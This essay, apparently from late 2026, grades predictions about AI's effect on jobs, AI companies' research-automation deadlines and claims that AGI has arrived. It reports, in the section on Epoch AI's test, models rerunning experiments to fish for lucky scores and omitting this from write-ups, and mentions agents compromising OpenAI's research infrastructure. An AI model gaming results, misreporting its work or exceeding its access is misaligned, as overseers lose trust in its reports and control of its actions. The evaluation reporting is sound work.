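That revenue is still small compared with what people earn. American employees receive something like $15 trillion a year in pay and benefits. If all $100 billion came from the US and each dollar replaced five dollars of pay, it would replace about 3% of that total. Much of the revenue comes from other countries, and much of it pays for AI that helps workers rather than replaces them, so it is compatible with 4% unemployment. But if revenue tripled twice more and each dollar still replaced five dollars of pay, the figure would be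 about 30%.

Narayanan and Kapoor look right so far about employment and productivity, but the speed of adoption is evidence against expecting AI to follow the timetable of electrification. How long the change takes depends mainly on whether agents can speed up the reorganisation of work, for example by rewriting the old computer systems that get in their way. If they can, several decades is probably too long an estimate. Employment figures so far can't settle this, because both views allow for a period in which many people use AI and few lose their jobs.

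### Which predictions have failed?

The claim that Manus would replace half of white-collar jobs was completely wrong. Fink's worry about the graduates of 2026 did not come true either, judging by Fairlie and Wu's results. Zuckerberg was partly right, since agents were writing a large share of the code at some companies by the end of 2025, but engineers still had to direct and check them. Mostaque's prediction, which has a deadline of 31 December 2026, will almost certainly fail, because in November no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task.

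Judging by GDPval, Suleyman may already be right about performance, but his prediction is behind schedule on automation. For most white-collar computer tasks to be "fully automated", AI would have to do them without people by August 2027. At the end of 2025, it was assisting with only about one work task in eighteen.

The deadline for Amodei's prediction has not passed, but the prediction is behind schedule. The shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations grew by four percentage points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that pace it would reach only about 36% by May 2030, and AI may not have caused all of it. The unemployment part of his prediction is further behind. Both parts could still come true if AI's effects accelerate, as he expects. Altman has said that he expected more displacement by now.

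It is too early to judge Douglas's prediction, but independent experts expect something similar to take much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their median date as 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it arrives this century. That is a stricter test than being able to automate a job to an ordinary standard, but the difference is unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

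Altman's remark about customer support has no deadline, so it can't be proved wrong. In July 2026, McCrory wrote that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year, so his forecast can be checked in July 2027, almost three years before Amodei's deadline.

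## Are Anthropic's and OpenAI's own deadlines being met?

Anthropic expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 and will very probably miss that date. OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and, by its own definition, succeeded. Its next deadline, March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, could still be met. Another OpenAI forecast, about scientific discoveries, was much too modest.

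### How firm is Anthropic's date?

Anthropic misreported its source in the strongest version of its prediction. In March 2025 it wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, citing Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In that essay, Amodei wrote only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Anthropic was also more cautious about those years in its submission to the government, but it wrote there without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration".

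That leaves two predictions to grade. One gives powerful AI roughly even odds of arriving by early 2027, if "we expect" has its usual meaning. The other has a deadline of 20 January 2029 and is worded much more confidently. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that it implied a probability of about 80%. The second prediction could still come true if the first fails.

According to Greenblatt, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly the early-2027 view. Its leaders have been less specific since. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei said powerful AI was at most a few years away if the exponential trend continued, which is as consistent with 2029 as with 2027. In May, Clark (2026) wrote about the automation of AI research in *Import AI 455*. What appears to be an online summary of that essay, *AI R&D Automation*, gives a 60% chance of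 such automation by 2028. If that is Clark's figure, he can hardly have thought powerful AI more likely than not by early 2027, because an AI that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields could presumably do AI research too.

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic's submission based its date on "current research trajectories", so a slowdown could in principle excuse missing that date. But AI has improved faster since March 2025 than the trends at the time implied, so that excuse does not apply so far.

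### What should have happened in 2026

The deadline for Greenblatt's test of Anthropic's prediction is July 2027. The test covers three kinds of work, and AI research is the easiest to judge because the companies' own researchers will know whether they are still needed. If AI can automate AI research by then but not remote scientific work or office jobs, people will disagree about whether the prediction came true.

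July 2027 is late to find out whether powerful AI is a few months away, so Greenblatt also worked out what 2026 would look like if Anthropic were right. He started from the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI of about this ability appears in September 2027. In October 2025, he judged that real progress matched the scenario's June 2025, 27 months before that AI appears. Anthropic's date, which he took as March 2027, was only 17 months away, so he compressed the scenario's remaining events into 17/27 of the time, or about 60%, and adjusted the details by hand.

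| Date | If Anthropic were on schedule | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8x as productive; AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day | Anthropic's staff put their own output at about 4x; the METR horizon had been about 12 hours in February |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x; tasks of two weeks | Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May, with people directing it |
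| September 2026 | About 5x; tasks of many months | No model known to do this |
| December 2026 | Research engineering fully automated | METR horizon of up to 27 hours in November; engineers still direct the work |

Full automation of AI research would follow in February 2027 and powerful AI in March. Anthropic never endorsed this schedule. The schedule also assumes fairly smooth progress, so a sudden breakthrough could still produce powerful AI on time after a year of missed milestones.

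Greenblatt's task lengths in the table refer to randomly chosen engineering tasks inside an AI company. These are messier than METR's tasks, and he guessed that the horizon on them was half as long. By that estimate, a METR horizon of 27 hours corresponds to about 13.5 hours, or less than two working days, which is enough for the March milestone but far short of the later ones.

Greenblatt's June 2026 milestone of two weeks of work is 80 hours, which corresponds to 160 hours on METR's scale. At METR's recent pace, models would reach a working month, which is almost the same length, around September 2027, so the milestone would come more than a year late. If the rest of his schedule then held, powerful AI would arrive nine months later, in mid-2028, too late for Anthropic's first prediction but in time for its second.

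### The sceptic was too cautious as well

Greenblatt gave Anthropic's prediction only a 6% chance, mainly because it required progress far above existing trends. On METR's trend, models would reach a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. They reached the three-hour 80% horizon in April, eight months early, and Kinniment and colleagues measured a 50% horizon well above 16 hours in November. Greenblatt also expected AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $100 billion by May 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed that by July 2026.

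He had said in advance that if progress was faster than he expected but slower than the schedule above, he would move his own dates earlier, and he thought Anthropic should move its dates later. Both changes seem right. He underestimated progress in 2026 and Anthropic overestimated it, and Anthropic was further off on the length of tasks that AI can do.

The milestones for engineers' productivity are harder to grade. The 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in March was ahead of schedule if taken at face value, but Greenblatt's multiple covers all of a research engineer's work, including meetings, and people are bad at estimating such multiples. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about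 the overall level of risk.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR tried to measure the pace of research at Anthropic directly, which would make productivity surveys less important. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

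The main measurement combines many benchmarks into one index and compares its growth since October 2025 with its growth over the previous year and a half. METR found that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR suggests that the last figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores are too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

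If progress is 90% faster and AI causes about four-fifths of that, as METR guessed, AI alone makes progress about 70% faster. Greenblatt had expected a 70% speedup if AI made engineers ten times as productive, a level he thought had only a 15% chance of being reached by the end of 2026.

It is more likely that Greenblatt's conversion was too pessimistic than that Anthropic's engineers are already far past the September milestone. He was considering AI that speeds up engineering alone, but by late 2026 AI was also analysing experiments and monitoring training runs. METR's index also measures progress on well-defined tasks, where models tend to improve fastest. With the lower estimate of 1.4, AI's contribution would be only about 30%.

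Even at twice the old pace, research is still far from running without people. According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic's public wording leaned toward understating how much AI was speeding up its research. In its August risk report, the company said the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed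 that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The best evidence for Anthropic's date is the rising share of research work that Claude leads, meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The odds (the share Claude leads divided by the share it doesn't) rose from about 0.01 to 0.35. If they grew by the same factor over the next six months, Claude would lead more than 90% of the work by February 2027, when Greenblatt's schedule calls for full automation.

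A curve drawn through two points is weak evidence, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind them. Leading a task under supervision is also easier than working without it. In June, Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet" about AI that designs its own successor. Still, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers in 2027, so Greenblatt's 6% may now be too low for AI research alone. But powerful AI also requires Nobel-level ability in most other fields, and Greenblatt thought reaching that from automated engineering might take one to four years.

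### OpenAI's research intern

Altman announced OpenAI's deadlines in October 2025: the company wanted AI that could help with research as well as an intern by September 2026, and a stronger system, able to work as a researcher, by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The dates were goals as much as forecasts. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said OpenAI was sharing its internal planning dates and that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them".

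On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its first goal, an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result itself.

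Much of the evidence showed how heavily OpenAI's researchers used agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day worked by a person. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. There were also less direct signs that agents were useful. Fewer people were posting in a main internal channel for technical help, and attendance fell at office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments. One team stopped holding them so that it could work on other improvements.

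OpenAI estimated how often agents succeeded by having another AI agent classify the outcomes of researchers' requests, excluding those with uncertain outcomes. The success rate generally rose between January and July, but agents still needed a lot of steering. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) highlights that even among successful tasks of four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention.

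Interventions don't disqualify the system, since the definition allows for human direction, and human interns need help too. The word "can" in the definition leaves open how often the system must succeed. OpenAI met its deadline if finishing one three-day task in ten is enough, but its own later figures show that it missed the deadline if the system must succeed more often than not.

### What the November figures imply

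OpenAI published those figures on 18 November in a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026). The figures count the delegated tasks that agents finished without human intervention.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Inference code is also one of the examples in Greenblatt's schedule, in which an AI asked in June 2026 to write a complete, efficient inference system for an unfamiliar chip would usually succeed.

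The table's data on real work also allow a rough check on METR's trend. In October the odds of success were about 0.85 for the shorter tasks and 0.54 for the longer ones, so doubling a task's length cut the odds by a little over a third. At that rate, an agent would succeed half the time on tasks a little over two hours long. METR's figure a month later, for different models on cleaner tasks, was up to 27 hours. That is about twelve times as long, whereas Greenblatt had guessed a factor of two.

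The growth rates agree much better. In March the odds were about 0.30 and 0.15, so doubling the task length halved them. Converting the improvement into task length with either month's slope gives a horizon on OpenAI's tasks that doubled every three to five months, a range that includes METR's 3.6 months. This supports the claim that AI is worse at messy work but improves at it about as fast.

OpenAI acknowledged that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, and that researchers may simply have learned which tasks to hand over. If so, the true growth would be slower.

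If it isn't, the agents' horizon on OpenAI's own tasks would be between three and twelve working days by March 2028. An agent like that would be a great help to a research team, and OpenAI's goal, an AI researcher that works "under human supervision", is much easier to meet than Greenblatt's full automation. Whether OpenAI meets it may again depend on OpenAI's own definition. Someone who thinks a researcher should be able to run a project of several months would probably say it hadn't.

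The company's staff already value agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The median researcher's use of agents had risen to $2,400 a day. But the researchers interviewed also criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra had come from people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If that is accurate, agents have begun to help come up with research ideas, where they have been weakest.

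Safety problems could delay the researcher more than a lack of ability could. In July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it again restricted experiments with Astra because of early evidence of critical hacking ability. Computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by a further 59% in a week, but total use barely changed because researchers shifted most of it to other models. A longer pause for safety would be a good reason for OpenAI to miss its date.

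### Discoveries came sooner than OpenAI expected

In 2025 OpenAI forecast that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. By May 2026 one of its models had disproved a major conjecture connected with the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question in geometry. OpenAI's *Milestone* page lists the disproof among the company's landmarks. Hundreds of further mathematical results followed in October. The forecast was literally true, since a system capable of large discoveries can also make small ones, but it understated progress enough to mislead anyone who planned around it.

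The company that helped build these systems underestimated them by a wide margin only months ahead, so the people running AI companies don't always overstate what AI will do. Its forecast was also wrong in a field where a computer can check the answer. During the same period, OpenAI's agents failed at most of the inference code that OpenAI staff gave them. A good forecast would have had to anticipate both the unexpected progress and these failures.

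### Can AI invent a training method?

OpenAI and Anthropic choose what they measure internally. Two outside groups have instead given agents a research question and let them work on it without help.

Epoch AI tested whether models could match a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper that introduced it. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access, and instructions to develop a new training method that would beat a strong existing one.

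GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment. Its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for this and excluded improvements that broke the rules. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement, according to Owen's full report (2026).

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their notes show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned those repeats only briefly, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left out its own.

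Knowing the published method helped the models less than one would expect. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, rebuilt part of the method without acknowledging it and got the highest score, but still didn't fully solve the task. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 could not match the published result even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. So besides lacking ideas, the models struggle to make a known idea work.

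The comparison is harsh in one respect, because Epoch chose a human method that had succeeded, and nobody published a paper about the many that failed. A typical research team with the same question and computing time might not have matched it either. The test also covers only one invention.

It may also understate what a company could do with such models. If a single attempt has a 2% chance of producing something valuable, a hundred independent attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. A large laboratory could easily afford a hundred attempts at several thousand dollars each, but this works only if it can tell which attempt succeeded. If every agent keeps trying for a lucky score and hides that it did so, the best-looking result will often be the luckiest one, and people will have to repeat the promising experiments themselves.

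### Can AI write a publishable paper?

Many research questions have no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on two such questions, each the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

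They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions similar to the human authors'. They then tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, found nothing, and presented that as an important finding.

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out where the work went wrong. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Both finished early, with more than half of the model budget unspent. They asked for criticism, as instructed, and AI reviewers spotted many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they exceeded the conference's length limit.

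This fits a competent programmer who has never done research. It also matches what OpenAI's staff say about their agents' judgment, which makes it more believable than it would be from two papers alone.

The test was open to bias. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves, so they might have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan are also well known for arguing that AI will transform the economy slowly. They released the reviews and most of the material so that others could check the verdict. Blind review would not obviously be fairer. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, one would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Such disagreement affects borderline papers most, though, and the AI's papers were not borderline, with scores of 1 and 2 out of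 6.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software to see whether a different model would do better. This setup failed in nearly all the same ways. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

Both tests are consistent with OpenAI's claim to have built an intern, because an intern works under direction and these agents had none. They are also consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's research has sped up, since a researcher with good judgment can get a lot out of an agent that lacks it. But they are strong evidence against powerful AI by early 2027, which would have to do this work alone and do it better than the people who rejected those two papers. For OpenAI's automated researcher, the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is more relevant. A company can make up for a low success rate by running an agent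 a hundred times if a score identifies the best result, but when the results are papers, someone would have to read them all to find a good one.

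## Has AGI already arrived, as some industry leaders say?

AGI, as OpenAI's charter defines it, had not arrived by early December 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, believes it has, and Altman expected OpenAI to have a system it would call AGI by the end of the year. Their best evidence is that AI settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics that autumn. But the models released in the same months could not be trusted with an office job and still misread pictures that people find easy to interpret.

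### What the leaders said

In an August 2026 interview with Heath (2026) for TIME's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, Altman said he expected that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system it would call AGI, according to the summary in eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). He also thought that Astra, a then-unreleased OpenAI model, would be the first that "invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing". Mark Chen, one of the company's research leaders, said OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI.

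Altman's forecast has a deadline, but it concerns an internal system and what OpenAI would call it. The company could fulfil the forecast by announcing that it has AGI, or by deciding so privately. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) took him to mean that OpenAI would declare AGI "achieved internally" by December, but also criticised talk of AGI dates as "ill defined and unaccountable". Chen's percentage isn't based on a defined scale. If progress towards AGI is like Karpathy's nines of reliability, the last 20% could take longer than the first 80%.

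On 26 August an investment analyst asked Jensen Huang how AGI would affect demand for Nvidia's chips. Huang replied that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", according to the transcript of NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), and then called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". He thought it mattered more that AI was doing useful work and that companies could sell its output at a profit. In *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), the Chinese outlet 新智元 declared in a heading above the remark that AGI had been achieved. The heading left out "for many tasks", an important qualification because the G in AGI stands for general, and a system can outperform every person at one task, as a chess computer does, without being general.

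Brockman went further when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. He told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He had been vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before the release, where he called AGI a "blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

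Altman had already made a similar claim and withdrawn it. Early in 2026 he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs (The Verge, *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*). Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said he didn't think "we are anywhere close" (AivoraAI, *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026*, 2026). By July Altman considered AGI very close and GPT-5.6 near the threshold, but he did not say which of the breakthroughs, if any, had been made since (龙, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, reporting on a podcast).

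In early December he spoke mostly about what would come next. At Amazon's cloud conference on 1 December he called the rate of change "astonishing", and *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (Moore, 2026) takes its title from that remark. According to Sanders, he said in the podcast released on 6 December that governments would have to limit how intelligent models become relative to people, so that people can still understand and predict the future. He declined to make a confident prediction about 2029. OpenAI had still not publicly announced the system he had forecast in August.

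### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. That rate is very high for open problems, since a good mathematician would expect to make progress on almost none of the same list. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes such checking.

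The same day, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which means computer scientists believe no fast method can do it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

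A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November. The hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

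These results meet the standard Altman set in August, because a model has invented new things that matter. If general intelligence is mainly the ability to work out by reasoning what nobody understood before, it is hard to name a person who has more of it than this model.

However, mathematicians had posed all the famous problems, and had spent decades explaining why they were interesting and which approaches fail. Hassabis wants AGI to come up with groundbreaking conjectures. Moshkovitz's comment suggests that AI can solve problems in original ways, which is a step towards that. But choosing the problem is a different skill, and agents have done it badly in tests of AI research. Success in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, is also weaker evidence of ability in law or management for an AI than for a person.

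### A game without instructions

François Chollet's test ARC-AGI-3 measures something closer to learning. An agent has to play an unfamiliar video game without being told the rules or the goal. According to 新智元, it sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a few keys to press. Each game has at least six levels, and a player who needs five moves for the first may need fifty for the sixth. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%.

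| Date | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best models at launch | Standard | Under 1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Nvidia's agent software, public demonstration games only | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 79% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

Opus 5 had scored about 30% without Nvidia's software. According to 新智元, Nvidia didn't change the model but added a memory that persists when the model runs out of room for text, so that the agent doesn't repeat old mistakes. It also added a supervisor program that watches the agent and pushes it towards a new strategy when it keeps repeating the same steps. Chollet replied within hours that a perfect score on the public demonstration games is not a perfect score on the benchmark. That objection doesn't apply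 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%, which ARC Prize verified.

Whether a score achieved with a special set-up should count depends on how general the set-up is. If memory and a supervisor help an agent with any new task, they are part of the system people will use, just as notes are a fair aid for someone learning a game. But if engineers shaped the set-up around this test, the score partly reflects their intelligence, and the agent may need their help again with the next unfamiliar task. Running the same set-up, unchanged, on a completely different task would show which is the case. Until someone does, 70% to 79% is the safer estimate of how well a model copes with something new.

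Even that is a large rise for eight months. By November, anyone who had cited the March scores as proof that language models cannot learn from experience should have changed their mind.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

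A top model would get about 11 to 22 questions wrong in a single run, but there are about 76 that it can't be relied on to answer correctly, and a user has no easy way to tell which they are. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. The test is deliberately hard for models, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. People make careless mistakes too, but someone who could prove theorems as well as these models, the best available, would not normally struggle to see what is in a picture.

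Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Much of the disagreement about AGI is over which of the two matters. Someone who points to the Riemann hypothesis is talking about the best that AI can do, and is right that this is now superhuman in at least one field. An employer has to care about the worst it does in everyday work. The same models can therefore look like AGI to a mathematician and like an erratic trainee to the Epoch AI staff who graded their work.

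These tests used public models, whereas Altman was talking about an internal one. The difference could matter, since unreleased models produced both the October manuscripts and Claude's counterexample. But the evidence from inside the companies is not much more favourable. OpenAI's figures on delegated tasks and METR's study of Anthropic both showed that AI still needed people for much of the research.

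### One definition at a time

| Definition of AGI | Met by early December 2026? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's minimal AGI: the cognitive things people can typically do | Nearly | Strong in text, weaker at vision and consistency |
| Huang's in 2024: does well on every test given to a computer | Nearly | Passes professional exams, but has not mastered every test |
| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous, and better than people at most economically valuable work | No | Most whole jobs still need a person to direct and correct the work |
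| Musk's: smarter than the smartest human | No | Superhuman in mathematics, but not across the board |
| Anthropic's powerful AI: above Nobel level in most fields, working alone | No | Independent research outside mathematics is still poor |
| Hassabis's: everything human cognition can do | No | Uneven, and still weak at learning from experience |

Someone could disagree with either "nearly". Legg's threshold is what people can *typically* do, and a typical person can't draft a contract or debug a program, so models far exceed it in specialist knowledge. If that knowledge can make up for weak visual perception, minimal AGI has arrived. But it seems more natural to read the definition as requiring every ability on the list, in which case minimal AGI hasn't quite arrived.

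OpenAI's leaders should be using the charter's definition, and the case that Astra meets it rests on tests such as GDPval, where GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in most comparisons. But "outperform" means doing better, so a tie isn't enough, and agents did far worse on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Astra is stronger than the models behind those results, and in a demonstration it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also booking a tennis court. Axios added that it remained to be seen how well Astra would do such things in the real world without critical errors. If "economically valuable work" includes physical jobs, Astra is even further from meeting the charter's standard.

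Hassabis's definition raises a harder question about what counts as learning. Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that real AGI would have to keep learning, and that agents had become so useful because they could write things down. Brockman replied that he cares whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and that whether it stores its memories in the model itself or in a file of notes is a detail. He was surprised by how much agents could do with a simple scratchpad.

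The jump in Opus 5's score supports him, since memory was one of only two things Nvidia added. But he also said that OpenAI had painstakingly written "skills" over the year, files of instructions that show its models how the company does things, and that a number of them made Astra perform worse. This counts against him, because it shows that notes that help one model can hinder the next. Some kinds of learning are also hard to write down. A new accountant can note that a certain client always sends receipts late, but she couldn't fully write down the feel for wrong-looking figures that she develops over a few years. So a scratchpad gives an agent part of what Hassabis is asking for, but nobody yet knows how much.

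### Who gets to decide?

For several years, declaring that AGI had arrived would have had commercial consequences. Under deals from 2023, Microsoft had exclusive rights that would last until OpenAI officially declared that it had achieved AGI, as The Verge explained in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’*. This gave OpenAI a reason to define AGI loosely and Microsoft a reason to define it strictly. The Verge had heard that OpenAI planned to combine its language models into a single "AGI" offering, possibly to declare AGI sooner. It also cited reports that Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profits.

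Accountants can check a profit threshold, but profit is the wrong measure of AGI because it also depends on competition. Three companies with equally good AGI might all earn little if they undercut each other's prices, while a mediocre system without competitors could make a fortune. OpenAI is also some way from the threshold. TIME put its annualised revenue at about $40 billion in August, so even if every dollar were profit, reaching $100 billion would take two and a half years at that rate. The word "capable" would also have been open to legal dispute.

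In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft revised the agreement. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it, and Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if AGI came first. This removed much of what OpenAI could gain by declaring early. By September 2026 Stratechery's interviewer thought AGI was "finally" out of the agreement altogether, and Brockman did not correct him.

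If that is right, OpenAI can now call a model AGI with little legal consequence, and the panel that might have judged the claim has no reason to meet. No scientific body or regulator certifies AGI either. OpenAI has other reasons to use the word. It is preparing for a possible stock market listing by 2027, and 新智元 argues that Altman has to invoke AGI before then because Anthropic would list first and at a much higher valuation.

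The fairest way to grade Altman's forecast at the end of December is to ask whether OpenAI says it has an internal system that it calls AGI and, separately, whether that system meets the charter's definition. Such a claim would not be surprising, given what Brockman has already said. Judging whether the system meets the definition will require evidence from people outside the company about the work it can do.

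### Do companies lower the bar?

Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that experts have often accused OpenAI of shifting the goalposts and watering down its original goal. There is a fair amount of evidence for this. OpenAI used to say that AGI could "elevate humanity", but in December 2024 Altman told an audience at the New York Times DealBook Summit that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less" (reported by Heath in The Verge). He said the world would go on in mostly the same way, and that a long continuation from AGI to superintelligence would follow. The great changes that people used to expect from AGI were now expected from superintelligence.

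A month later Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term". By then OpenAI had drawn up a five-level scale: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations, the last meaning AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. None of the levels is labelled AGI, as enlightenedspectator points out, and Altman said you could find people who would call each of them that. In October 2025 he said he would rather aim for an automated AI researcher than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. In August 2026 he went back to predicting AGI by name.

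Some of what he said is true. AGI is a sloppy term, and an automated researcher is easier to recognise. The five levels, which OpenAI fixed in 2024, are also a better yardstick than the word. The autumn's mathematics is good evidence that AI has reached the "innovators" level and no evidence that it has reached "organisations". But his claim that AGI would matter less lets him say he predicted it if OpenAI announces AGI and life goes on as before. Life would also go on as before if the system fell short of AGI, so the lack of upheaval can't support the announcement.

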